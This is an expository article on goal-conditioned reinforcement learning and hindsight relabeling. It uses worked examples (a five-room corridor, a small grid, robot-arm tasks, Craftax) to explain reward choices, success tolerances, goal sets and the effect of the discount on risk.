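# Goal-conditioned rewards and hindsight relabeling in reinforcement learning

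## Background: training an agent that is told which goal to reach

In reinforcement learning, an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or a simulated character, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number computed by rules the designer chooses. The task is ordinarily fixed. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a goal at the start of each attempt, such as a place to reach or a position for an object, and the reward depends on that goal. Hindsight relabeling helps the agent learn more from failed attempts. It replaces the goal in the record of an attempt with one that the attempt did reach, and the agent learns from the record as if that had been the original goal.

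### A robot in a corridor

A robot in a corridor of five rooms, A to E, has to get to room E. The *state* $s$ is the room the robot is in. In each room it has two *actions*, left and right, and an action $a$ produces a *transition* to a next state $s'$. For example, going right from C leads to D, while going left from A runs into a wall and leaves the robot in A. The same action can also lead to different states by chance, such as when the wheels slip, so in general transitions are described by the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state given the current state and action. After each transition the robot receives a *reward*, which here is 1 for entering E and 0 otherwise, and the attempt ends when the robot reaches E. The record of one attempt, from the first state to the last, is a *rollout*, or trajectory.

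The robot should care about later rewards as well as the next one, but somewhat less. A *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 does this, and the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards is the *return*:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts in C and goes right twice collects 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. If it first goes back to B, it needs four steps, and the return falls to $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Without the discount, both routes would have a return of 1, so the return would not favor the shorter one.

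A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The *Q-function* of a policy, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. $Q^*$ is the same quantity for the best possible policy. In the corridor, $Q^*(C, \text{right}) = 0.9$ and $Q^*(C, \text{left}) = 0.729$. A robot with the right values of $Q^*$ needs no map, because it can take the action with the highest value in whatever room it is in.

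To find these values, reinforcement learning uses the fact that the value of an action now depends on the values of the actions available next. This is the *Bellman equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the possible next states. Suppose the wheels slip one time in five and leave the robot where it was. Then $Q^*(D, \text{right}) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times Q^*(D, \text{right})$, which works out at about 0.976, slightly below the 1 that a reliable robot would get.

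A learner usually doesn't know the probabilities. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the average with whatever happened, and moves the current estimate part of the way towards it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which we set to 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0. The first time the robot steps from D into E, $Q(D, \text{right})$ rises to 0.5. The next time it steps from C to D, it gets no reward, but $Q(D, \text{right})$ is now 0.5, so $Q(C, \text{right})$ rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.225$. With more trips, the estimates for earlier rooms also rise above 0, one room at a time.

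With five rooms, the estimates fit in a table. For larger problems, a neural network computes them, and the best-known method of this kind is the deep Q-network (DQN). Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) summarize how it works in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the paper that gave hindsight relabeling its standard form. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest current estimate and sometimes acts at random. It stores each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a *replay buffer*, a large memory of past experience. Between attempts, the training program draws random batches from the buffer and adjusts the network to shrink the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. The program can therefore reuse a transition many times, long after the policy that produced it has changed.

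### Learning from data that another policy produced

An agent can reuse old transitions only if its learning method can use data from a different policy. An *on-policy* method learns about the policy that generates the data, so it has to discard the data once that policy changes. An *off-policy* method can learn about a target policy from data generated by a different policy, called the behavior policy.

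The difference matters most when a method estimates values by averaging whole returns. Suppose an agent chooses once between left, with a return of 0, and right, with a return of 1. The behavior policy picks each half the time, so the average return over ten attempts is about 0.5. But the target policy goes right 90% of the time, so its true value is 0.9, and the plain average is too low by about 0.4.

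An *importance weight* corrects this. It is the probability of the action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behavior policy. Right gets a weight of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$ and left gets $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. The weighted average over the ten attempts is $(5 \times 1.8 \times 1 + 5 \times 0.2 \times 0)/10 = 0.9$, as it should be. McGill University's *Off-Policy Learning* (2022), a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule by multiplying and dividing by the same probability:

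$$\sum_a \pi(a) f(a) = \sum_a b(a)\, \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}\, f(a)$$

with $\pi$ for the target policy, $b$ for the behavior policy and $f$ for the quantity to average. The weights themselves average 1 under the behavior policy (here, half of 1.8 plus half of 0.2). The rule has one requirement, coverage: the behavior policy must at least occasionally take every action that the target policy might take. No weight can make up for an action that nobody tried.

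For a rollout of many steps, the weight is the product of the weights at each step. The transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, so the learner doesn't need to know them. But the products can quickly become very large. If the choice above comes up ten times in a row, a rollout that goes right every time has a weight of $1.8^{10}$, about 357, and the behavior policy produces such a rollout only once in 1,024 attempts on average. These rare rollouts account for about a third of the total weight on average, so the estimate depends heavily on whether one is sampled. A common remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts, which adds a small bias but makes the estimates much steadier.

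Q-learning mostly avoids this trouble. Its update starts from an action the agent took, then uses the best next action according to the current estimates, regardless of what the agent did next. The update therefore needs no ratio of policies. This makes Q-learning and its relatives off-policy methods, so they suit a replay buffer of old or borrowed experience.

### Adding the goal

Now let the destination vary. At the start of each attempt the robot receives a *commanded goal* $g$, one of the five rooms, which stays the same until the attempt ends. (The verb is that of Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, who call acting towards a goal "commanding" it.) The reward $r_g$ is now 1 for entering room $g$. A robot in C should go left for A and right for E, so the policy needs $g$ as an input along with $s$, and so does the Q-function.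 $Q(s,a,g)$ is the expected discounted reward for goal $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The Bellman equation carries the goal along unchanged:

$$Q^*(s,a,g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_g + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a',g) \,\right]$$

If we treat the pair $(s,g)$ as the state, the corridor becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with 25 states instead of 5, where $g$ never changes during an attempt. Any standard algorithm will run on it.

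Treating the pair as a single lump does throw something away, however. In an arbitrary problem with 25 states, what happens in one state is no evidence about what happens in another. In this problem

$$p\big((s',g) \mid (s,g), a\big) = p(s' \mid s,a)$$

and $g$ has dropped out of the right-hand side. The commanded goal affects which action the robot chooses. Once the robot has chosen, the wheels, floor and walls respond in the same way whatever the command was.

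Relabeling relies on the fact that an action's outcome doesn't depend on which goal the robot was told to reach. Suppose the robot is told to reach E, tries going left from C, and lands in B. The reward is 0 for goal E, but the same transition is an equally good sample of what "left" does in C for a robot trying to reach B, and for that goal the reward is 1. The learner can use the transition for goal B without a new attempt, as long as it can compute the reward for that goal. As Matthews and colleagues point out, the policy would generally have acted differently under the other goal, so relabeled data are off-policy and require a learning algorithm that can use such data.

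Transitions can depend on the goal $g$. For example, if someone in the corridor hears the command and opens doors for the robot, a rollout from one command is misleading about another. When transitions don't depend on $g$, each one is a fair sample for any goal chosen without regard to how the action turned out. But choosing a goal afterwards, because the robot happened to reach it, can introduce a separate error when outcomes depend on chance.

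### Many goals from one stream of experience

The idea of using each transition to learn about every goal is older than deep learning. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented DG-learning, an algorithm for goals that change over time. Instead of using a reward, it estimates $DG(s,a,g)$, the expected number of steps to reach $g$ from $s$ when the first action is $a$. The value is 0 if the agent is already at $g$; otherwise it is 1 plus the smallest value available from the next state. The agent picks the action with the lowest value.

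Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, a companion paper from the same year, described "all-goals updating", in which the agent updates its estimate for every possible goal after each transition, regardless of which one it was pursuing. The update depends on $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and the goal is "relevant only for bookkeeping purposes". The extra updates help only when the goal changes. With changing goals, DG-learning needed about a tenth of the data that Q-learning did. The work per step grows with the number of states, and the table grows with the square of that number, so a world with 1,000 states and 4 actions needs 4 million entries. Kaelbling suggested updating only a random subset of goals when updating all of them took too much computation, which is close to what most later methods do.

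Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, applied the idea to a physical robot with far too many states to list. Horde is a collection of learners, called demons, that each have their own reward and policy and all learn at the same time from one stream of sensor readings. In one experiment, the robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second, while eight demons each learned how to maximize a different sensor reading. All eight learned policies that were close to optimal, although the robot never followed any of them during training. A single demon in control of the robot needed about 25,000 steps, so training the eight in turn would have taken around 200,000, only twice as many. The advantage would grow with more demons, because they could learn from the same 100,000 steps. In another experiment, a demon trained on eight and a half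 hours of random wandering learned to turn the robot around and drive to a light.

Each demon covers only one goal, so a Horde can't estimate values for a goal that has no demon. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the demons with a single network that takes both the state and the goal as input. Nearby goals call for similar behavior, as nearby states do, and the network can use both similarities. One of their designs turns the state into one list of numbers and the goal into another, then combines the two lists into a value. They trained such a network on the estimates of 29 demons in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet. The network then approximated the values well for five pellets outside the training set.

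When Schaul and colleagues trained a network on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, it scored only 24% on goals in the fourth, where 0% is random behavior and 100% is optimal. They also trained a network directly with Q-learning, without demons, on randomly paired transitions and goals. This worked too, but training was prone to instability, and the network generalized well only after training on about a quarter of all possible state–goal pairs. Most goal-conditioned agents since then have still used this approach, with one network that takes the goal as an input and is updated for one or a few goals per transition.

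Matthews and colleagues recently returned to all-goals updating with a network that takes only the state as input and outputs values for every goal at once. On a version of the survival game Craftax with 512 goals, updating all of them slowed training by only 34% compared with updating one, whereas copying each transition 512 times was 264 times slower than their method. The network did well on hard goals but fell behind on some easy ones. They attributed this to the network having to spread its capacity over all 512 goals when only one matters at a time. Pairing it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network fixed most of the problem.

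### Why sparse rewards stall learning

A reward of 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else is a *sparse reward*, which separates success from failure but gives no information about progress. In a corridor of five rooms this does no harm, because a robot that moves at random soon reaches the right one. In a larger world it may never arrive, and then learning doesn't start. If all the Q-learning estimates begin at 0, they stay there until the first success, because $r$ and the best next estimate are both 0. A reward of −1 for every step short of the goal doesn't help, because a rollout that stopped one room short still looks as bad as one that went the wrong way. All the estimates fall towards $-1/(1-\gamma)$, which is −10 for $\gamma = 0.9$, and no action is rated above any other.

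Andrychowicz and colleagues use a toy problem to show how soon this becomes an obstacle. The state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting string into a random target string. A person who could see both strings would solve it at once, but an untrained agent visits at most $n+1$ of the $2^n$ strings in a rollout of $n$ steps. With 13 bits, it succeeds at best once in about 585 rollouts, and with 40 bits, once in about 27 billion. DQN on its own solved the problem only up to 13 bits.

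Giving the network the goal as an input doesn't solve this problem, because the network can't generalize from successes that never occurred. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that methods that push an agent to visit more varied states don't help either, because the agent already visits varied states and there are too many strings to search. But each failed rollout ended at some string, and if that string had been the goal, the same sequence of flips would have earned the reward.

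## Writing the goal and the test for success

To learn from a failed rollout, a program must identify which goal the rollout reached and recompute the reward for that goal. The designer therefore has to decide before training what a goal is, how to test whether a state satisfies it, and how much reward to give for success.

### From a state to its achieved goal

The *goal space* $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of goals the agent can receive. In the corridor, the goals were the five rooms, which were also the states. More often, a goal describes only part of the state. Let $\varphi(s)$ be the achieved goal of state $s$, and let the success test $f_g(s)$ be 1 if $s$ satisfies goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. Andrychowicz and colleagues require only that every state passes the test for its own achieved goal, so $f_{\varphi(s)}(s) = 1$. For example, if a state is a point $(x, y)$ and a goal is a value of $x$,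 then $\varphi(x, y) = x$. Every point with $x = 3$, such as (3, 7), satisfies the goal 3.

The most widely used examples are the simulated robot-arm tasks that Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, describe. The arm has to move its gripper to a point, push a box across a table, hit a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and move it. The state includes the positions and velocities of the gripper and the object, and the object's rotation. The goal is only three numbers, the target position of the object (or of the gripper in the reaching task). So $\varphi$ keeps three numbers from the state and drops the rest, and the test compares a distance with a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 5 cm:

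$$f_g(s) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \lVert \varphi(s) - g \rVert \le \varepsilon, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

At each step, the software reports the commanded goal and the achieved goal separately. OpenAI, which released the tasks, also let other programs call the reward function to recompute the reward after replacing the goal.

### Four ways to reward success

The robot-arm tasks use a *step penalty*: −1 for each step that ends short of the goal and 0 for a step that ends at it. Suppose for now that the attempt ends at the first success. An agent that takes $T$ penalized steps before the one that succeeds gets a return of

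$$-(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = -\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, the discount that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, this is about −9.1 for $T = 10$, −31.8 for $T = 50$, and −50 for an agent that never arrives. True values always lie between −50 and 0, so they clipped the network's training targets to that range.

The corridor used an *arrival reward*, which is 1 for the step that reaches the goal and 0 for every other step. The attempt ends when the goal is reached, and its return is $\gamma^T$. The step-penalty return is $(\gamma^T - 1)/(1-\gamma)$, which is the arrival return minus 1, multiplied by 50 when $\gamma = 0.98$. Subtracting a constant and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order of two returns or two average returns, so the step penalty and the arrival reward rank policies the same way, even when outcomes depend on chance.

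This holds only if nothing except success ends the attempt. If the attempt also ends when the box falls off the table, an agent that drops the box after 5 penalized steps has a return of −4.8, better than the −9.1 of an agent that succeeds after 10. Under the arrival reward, the drop earns 0 and the success earns 0.82. Without a discount, the arrival reward no longer favors shorter routes, but the step penalty still does. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) note in *OGBench*, a benchmark for agents that learn from fixed recordings, that with no discount and no randomness in the outcomes, the best possible step-penalty value is minus the length of the shortest path.

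An *occupancy reward* gives the agent 1 for every step it spends at the goal, without ending the episode. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) defines the reward this way. An agent that arrives after $T$ unrewarded steps and stays forever gets a return of $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, while one that passes through for a single step gets only $\gamma^T$. The agent can therefore do better by arriving slowly and staying than by arriving quickly and overshooting. With $\gamma = 0.98$, staying from $T = 50$ onwards gives a return of 18.2, while passing through at $T = 5$ gives 0.9.

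| Return with $\gamma = 0.98$ | $T = 10$ | $T = 50$ | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty, attempt ends at success | −9.1 | −31.8 | −50 |
| Arrival reward, attempt ends at success | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Occupancy reward, agent stays | 40.9 | 18.2 | 0 |
| Occupancy reward, agent passes through for one step | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0 |

Whether a reward of 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere favors reaching the goal or staying there depends on whether the attempt ends at the first success. In the robot-arm tasks, an attempt lasts 50 steps whether or not the agent succeeds, and the penalty resumes if the object leaves the target. The reward at each step is then the occupancy reward minus 1, so it favors staying. If a puck crosses the target at speed, the agent avoids the penalty for only a step or two. If the attempt ended at the first success, the same crossing would count as a complete success,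 because the goal doesn't specify the puck's velocity.

Some goals have several parts, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. For these, a version of OGBench with one fixed goal per task sets the reward to minus the number of unfinished parts. The tasks in *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) have up to 16 parts. The reward increases when the agent finishes a part, but it doesn't reflect progress within a part.

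Blier and Ollivier also define a reward that turns values into *probability densities*. If positions are continuous and movements are noisy, the chance of landing exactly on a chosen point is 0, so values under the occupancy reward shrink to 0 along with $\varepsilon$. To prevent this, they divide the reward by the volume of the region within $\varepsilon$ of the goal. For example, the chance that a puck stops within $\varepsilon$ of a point on a table, divided by the area of that disc, approaches the probability density at the point as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the limit, the reward is infinite at the goal and zero everywhere else, and $Q$ becomes a density over the goals the agent later reaches. For any one goal, a higher density still means a better action. Rescaling alone doesn't make learning easier, because the reward is larger but just as rare. Their method instead calculates the reward's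 average effect, so the agent doesn't have to hit the goal by luck.

### The cost of a tighter tolerance

When outcomes vary randomly in $n$ dimensions, the chance of landing within $\varepsilon$ of a goal scales as $\varepsilon^n$, because the volume of the target region scales the same way. Halving $\varepsilon$ in three dimensions therefore divides the chance by eight. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' pick-and-place task, the target lies somewhere above a 30 cm square, at a height of 10 to 45 cm. An object at a random point in that space would be within 5 cm of the target at most 1.7% of the time, and within 2.5 cm at most 0.2%. For a box that stays on the table, only two dimensions vary, and halving the tolerance from 5 cm to 2.5 cm cuts the chance from about 9% to about 2%. To hold a block at a given position and rotation, an agent has to get six independent quantities right, so halving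 every tolerance divides the chance by 64. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning without relabeling no longer learned by the time the number of dimensions reached six.

If outcomes don't depend on chance, a good policy can reach a goal point exactly, and its value needn't fall as the tolerance shrinks. But an agent that is still exploring acts partly at random, so it rarely succeeds when the tolerance is small. Relabeling avoids this problem because the achieved goal is at distance 0 from itself and passes the test at any tolerance.

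A loose tolerance can also leave the agent imprecise. With $\varepsilon$ at 5 cm, an object 4.9 cm from the target earns the same reward as one exactly on it, so the reward doesn't encourage the agent to get closer. Plappert and colleagues suggest making the success threshold an input to the value function, which would let one network learn about several levels of precision.

When a goal has several parts, the test also has to combine their errors. In one of Plappert and colleagues' tasks for a simulated robot hand, each of the five fingertips has a target position, and the *mean* distance from the targets has to be below 1 cm. A hand can therefore pass with four fingertips exactly in place and the fifth 4.9 cm away. Their block task has separate limits of 1 cm for position and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) for rotation, so accuracy in one can't make up for an error in the other.

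Success rates are hard to compare unless the tests match. Andrychowicz and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for the sliding puck, while the 2018 versions use 5 cm for both. A published formula can also be misleading. *GCHR* (2025), a relabeling paper that uses the same robot-arm tasks, gives the tolerance as 0.05 but compares it with the *squared* distance, which in meters would allow an error of 22 cm. The square is probably a mistake, since the tasks come from OpenAI's standard collection.

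### States, coordinates and images as goals

The simplest goal to define is a complete state, which Park and colleagues use in OGBench. Here $\varphi(s) = s$, so every recorded state can serve as a goal, and nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the state matter. But the agent has to reproduce the whole state. In OGBench's single-cube task, the state has 28 numbers, which describe the robot's joints, their velocities, the gripper and the cube. The benchmark's success test checks only that the cube is within 4 cm of its target position. An agent can therefore pass the test without reaching the full-state goal it was trained to pursue, for example by putting the cube in the right place with its arm at a different angle from the one in the goal state.

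This mismatch disappears if the designer picks out the relevant coordinates, such as the cube's position. But the designer has to know which coordinates matter, and a policy that has learned only about cube positions can't follow a command about the gripper.

An *image* of the desired outcome requires no coordinates, but it doesn't show which details matter. OGBench's images have 64 by 64 color pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and an exact match would require both the cube and the robot's arm to be where the goal image shows them. The image also has to show whatever the agent needs to know. Park and colleagues colored the floor of their mazes so the agent could work out its location, and made the robot's arm transparent so it wouldn't hide the objects.

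A goal can also be a *set of acceptable states*. Some of Plappert and colleagues' block tasks specify a rotation but no position, so the block can be anywhere in the hand. Their pen tasks ignore rotation around the pen's long axis. A *semantic condition*, such as "holding five pieces of wood", also accepts many states but needn't correspond to particular coordinates. People can state such conditions in ordinary language, but a program then has to check whether a state satisfies the sentence.

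### When one state satisfies many goals

Matthews and colleagues built their version of Craftax around semantic conditions because complete states wouldn't work as goals. The game generates a new world for each attempt and shows the agent only part of it, so the agent never sees the same observation twice. Their simpler version, Craftax-Classic, has 136 goals:

- 54 for holding an exact number, from 1 to 9, of one of six materials
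- 6 for having a particular tool
- 60 for having a particular type of block or terrain on a particular side
- 16 for having a creature or an arrow on a particular side

The full game's 512 goals also include reaching dungeon levels, enchanting equipment and raising the character's abilities. A program can check every goal from the agent's observation alone.

In one frame that Matthews and colleagues show, the agent has five pieces of wood, a stone pickaxe, and a furnace to its right. The frame satisfies at least three goals, and many other frames satisfy each of them. A function $\varphi$ that maps each state to a single achieved goal can return only one of the three. If $\varphi(s)$ is "five wood" and the program tests success by checking whether $\varphi(s) = g$, it will record the frame as a failure for the goal "has a stone pickaxe". Any other choice of $\varphi(s)$ would wrongly reject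 "five wood". The complete frame is too specific to use as the goal, since hardly any other frame with a pickaxe would match it.

When many states satisfy a goal but each state satisfies only one, a single map is enough. For example, every state with the box at a given point has the same achieved goal. The map fails when goals overlap. The program then needs a separate test for each goal, and each state has a set of achieved goals:

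$$\Phi(s) = \{\, g \in \mathcal{G} : f_g(s) = 1 \,\}$$

In Craftax this set usually has many members, so a relabeling method has to choose among them. Matthews and colleagues use an arrival reward. When the agent achieves its goal, it receives a new goal and continues in the same world, but the learning program treats the change of goal as the start of a new attempt.

The exact wording of a condition can make it much easier or harder to meet. After a billion steps of training in the full game, one agent succeeded in 81% of attempts to have exactly two arrows, but only 1% of attempts to have exactly one. The rate was 69% for four arrows and 1% for three, probably because the game makes arrows in pairs. An agent holding two arrows would have met the goal "at least one arrow".

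### Relabeling with sets of goals

Goals that overlap also allow more relabeling, because one achieved state is evidence about every goal it satisfies. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, use this to let a single network accept different success tests. Each goal is a reference state $g$ together with a *query* $q$, a list of zeros and ones that marks which of the state's $D$ coordinates count. The pair defines the set of states that match $g$ on the marked coordinates:

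$$\mathcal{G}(g, q) = \{\, s' : s'_i = g_i \ \text{ for every } i \text{ with } q_i = 1 \,\}$$

In practice, the test allows some error. It takes the average squared difference over the marked coordinates and compares it with a tolerance:

$$d_q(s', g) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\,(s'_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i q_i} \le \varepsilon_q$$

Suppose a state consists of a cube's $x$ and $y$ positions and the gripper's height. The reference state is (2, 5, 9), and the robot ends at (2, 5, 1). With the query (1, 1, 0), only the cube's position counts, so $d_q = 0$ and the attempt succeeds. With (1, 1, 1), $d_q = 64/3$, and the attempt fails unless the tolerance is very loose. A query of all ones makes the complete state the goal, and using the same query throughout gives ordinary coordinate goals.

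Their relabeling method works as follows:

1. Draw a transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ from a recorded rollout.
2. Draw a reference state $g$. For training the value function, this is a later state from the same rollout half the time, the current state 20% of the time, and a random recorded state 30% of the time.
3. Draw a query $q$.
4. Recompute success with the test for $g$ and $q$.
5. Give the network the query, the current state and the reference state, with learned filler values in place of the unmarked coordinates. The network also receives the complete current state, because it still needs to know where the arm is in order to move it.
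6. Update the network with whatever learning algorithm it already uses.

In the main version, a query marks all the coordinates, a random selection of them, or a block of neighboring ones, so the designer doesn't need to know what any coordinate means. Vélez García and colleagues tested this with five learning algorithms on OGBench. On tasks that involve moving objects, average success rose from 24.5% with complete states as goals to 55.0% with goal sets. Training only on the coordinates in the official test gave 60.6%, but that requires choosing the test in advance. In a maze where the state contains little besides the agent's position, all three methods scored about 47%, as expected if the gains come from ignoring irrelevant coordinates.

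The results for a four-legged robot in a maze fit this explanation less well. Most of the state describes the robot's body, which is not part of the goal, so goal sets should have helped. The success rate rose with two algorithms but fell from 82% to 54% with a third and from 61% to 30% with a fourth.

Some of the gains may also depend on weak baselines. Vélez García and colleagues used goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning with complete states as goals, and measured success rates of 29% on a single-cube task and 12% on a task with several kinds of object. Park and colleagues had reported 68% and 51% for the same algorithm and tasks. Goal sets raised the newer rates to 92% and 29%, which is still below the earlier 51% on the second task. The two groups used different training schedules, and some of the other baselines were higher in the newer study.

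Vélez García and colleagues also gave one trained network seven different success tests, changing only the query. They compared it with a network that had trained on complete states:

| What has to match | Complete-state goals | Goal sets |
|---|---|---|
| Cube position (official test) | 93% | 100% |
| Cube rotation | 58% | 57% |
| Cube position and rotation | 52% | 29% |
| Cube position, lifted off the table | 65% | 99% |
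| Gripper position | 78% | 98% |
| Gripper position and rotation | 72% | 99% |
| Gripper position, rotation and opening | 59% | 85% |

The network did well on most of the tests but worse than the baseline when both the position and rotation of the cube mattered. Vélez García and colleagues suggest that the recordings may contain too few useful examples, or that learning about one coordinate may interfere with learning about another. The choice of queries during training may also have contributed. A block of neighboring coordinates can cover exactly the gripper's coordinates, but no single block can cover just the cube's position and rotation, because four other numbers separate them in the state. That can't be the whole explanation, because goal sets also didn't help with rotation alone, whose coordinates are adjacent.

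Queries can require chosen coordinates to match a reference state, but they can't express goals like "at least five pieces of wood" or "the cube is in either drawer". Such goals need their own success tests, as in Craftax. Vélez García and colleagues note that using the method with images would first require a way to represent the objects in a scene, because a block of pixels doesn't reliably correspond to any one object.

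## How the commanded goal changes which action is good

In goal-conditioned learning, an action's value depends on the goal, because the same move can bring the agent closer to one goal and take it further from another. In the grid below, S is the agent's position, # is a wall, and X and Y are two possible goals.

```
X # Y
. S .
. # .
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall wastes a step by leaving it where it is. Suppose it gets the arrival reward, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Going right from S leaves it one step from Y, so $Q^*(S, \text{right}, Y) = 0.9$. Going left leaves it three steps from Y, which lowers the value to $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

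| Action in S | $Q^*$ for goal X | $Q^*$ for goal Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Up or down (wall) | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Right | 0.729 | 0.9 |

Going right is the best action for goal Y but the worst for goal X, worse even than walking into a wall. Left and right both average 0.8145 across the two columns, so the average doesn't help us choose between them.

The same applies to whole rollouts. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that sets out for B and ends up at C. Its rollout is an example of how to reach C, but also evidence that those actions are a poor way to reach B. Methods that only imitate relabeled rollouts discard the evidence about B. The paper's method therefore trains on each rollout as a success for C, and also as a failure for B if a learned similarity measure puts the final state far from B.

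### The discount and the cost of risk

The best action for a goal can also change with the discount. Suppose a short route takes 4 unrewarded steps before the step that reaches the goal but works only 80% of the time, while a long route takes 12 such steps and always works. Under the arrival reward, a route that succeeds with probability $p$ after $T$ unrewarded steps has value $p\gamma^T$.

| Route | $\gamma = 0.98$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
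|---|---|---|
| Short, works 80% of the time | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Long, always works | 0.78 | 0.28 |

The agent should take the long route if $\gamma$ is 0.98 and the short one if it is 0.9. The two routes are equally good when $\gamma^8 = 0.8$, at $\gamma \approx 0.972$. In general, the short route, which saves eight steps, is better if it works more than $\gamma^8$ of the time. That threshold is 85% for $\gamma = 0.98$ but only 43% for $\gamma = 0.9$. Lowering $\gamma$ to make learning easier therefore also makes the agent accept a higher risk of failure.

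People often interpret the discount as the chance that the attempt continues after each step. A discount of 0.9 makes a robot hurry, which makes sense if its battery has a one in ten chance of failing at each step. Without any such risk, the robot hurries for no reason.

The trade-off arises only when outcomes depend on chance. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, each route either reaches the goal or doesn't, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that discounting favors the fastest safe route.

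The step penalty gives the same ranking of the two routes, unless failure ends the attempt early, as dropping the box does. Ending early stops the penalties, so the agent prefers the short route no matter how rarely it works.

One remedy is to move $\gamma$ closer to 1. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this works if attempts have a maximum length and the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. When $\gamma$ is above some threshold below 1, the best policy is the one most likely to succeed, and ties go to the policy with the shortest successful attempts. They applied discounting to language models that solve math problems, where each word fragment the model writes is a step and a correct answer is the goal. This made the models' reasoning substantially shorter without reducing accuracy.

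But the threshold depends on the task. If the short route worked 99% of the time instead of 80%, the agent would choose the long one only if $\gamma$ exceeded 0.9987. The values of the two routes would then be within about 1% of each other, and a neural network's estimates could easily be off by more than that.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, argue that tuning $\gamma$ alone can't solve the problem, because discounting always shrinks the value of a long route, however reliable it is. In their method, the designer sets a minimum probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state, and the agent looks for the policy that meets it at the lowest cost, such as battery use. To estimate the probability, they divide the discounted value by the average discount over successful attempts. This correctly gives $0.738/0.922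 = 0.8$ for the short route and $0.785/0.785 = 1$ for the long one. In their theory, the undivided value is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability, but the divided one is only an approximation when a network has to learn both the value and the average discount. In simulated control tasks, the method had lower costs than earlier ones and met the safety requirement more often.

*C-Learning* (2020) instead gives the agent a deadline. With 10 steps, only the short route can work, while with 20 the long one is more reliable. The paper also discusses making the discount an input, but uses a deadline partly because it is easier for a person to interpret. All these methods need accurate risk estimates, which relabeling can distort.

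### Arriving in a good position for the next goal

An agent often has to reach several goals in a row. For a long task, a planner may choose a series of waypoints and give the agent the next one each time it reaches the previous one. If a waypoint specifies only a position, the agent can reach it at different speeds or facing different ways, and some of these make the next waypoint hard or impossible to reach.

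Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026), in *A tale of two goals*, illustrate this with a grid in which a goal specifies only the column. The agent starts in column 0, chooses one of four rows, and can then only move right or wait. The first row ends at column 1, the second at column 2, and so on. Every row satisfies the goal "column 1", but only the fourth leads to column 4. An agent given only the goal "column 1" takes the nearest row and gets stuck at column 1.

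Serris and colleagues' method gives the policy two goals as inputs, the next waypoint and one further along the plan. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each waypoint it reaches, so if it reaches the first in a way that rules out the second, it loses the later reward. The version that worked best, GCP-2, takes the next two waypoints as inputs. They compared it with an agent that knew only the final goal and one that knew only the next waypoint. All three used the same off-policy algorithm with hindsight relabeling, and an expert planner supplied the waypoints.

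They tested the agents on four simulated tasks:

- **Car:** steer around corners at a constant speed. A car that hits a wall stays stuck.
- **Ball:** push a ball through a maze, slowing down for the turns.
- **Cart:** move a cart to a position and stay there while balancing a pole on it.
- **Humanoid:** walk to a position without falling over.

These were the average success rates at the end of 50 training runs:

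| Task | Final goal only | Next waypoint only | Next two waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 86% | 20% | 100% |
| Ball | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Cart | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Humanoid | 0% | 0% | 46% |

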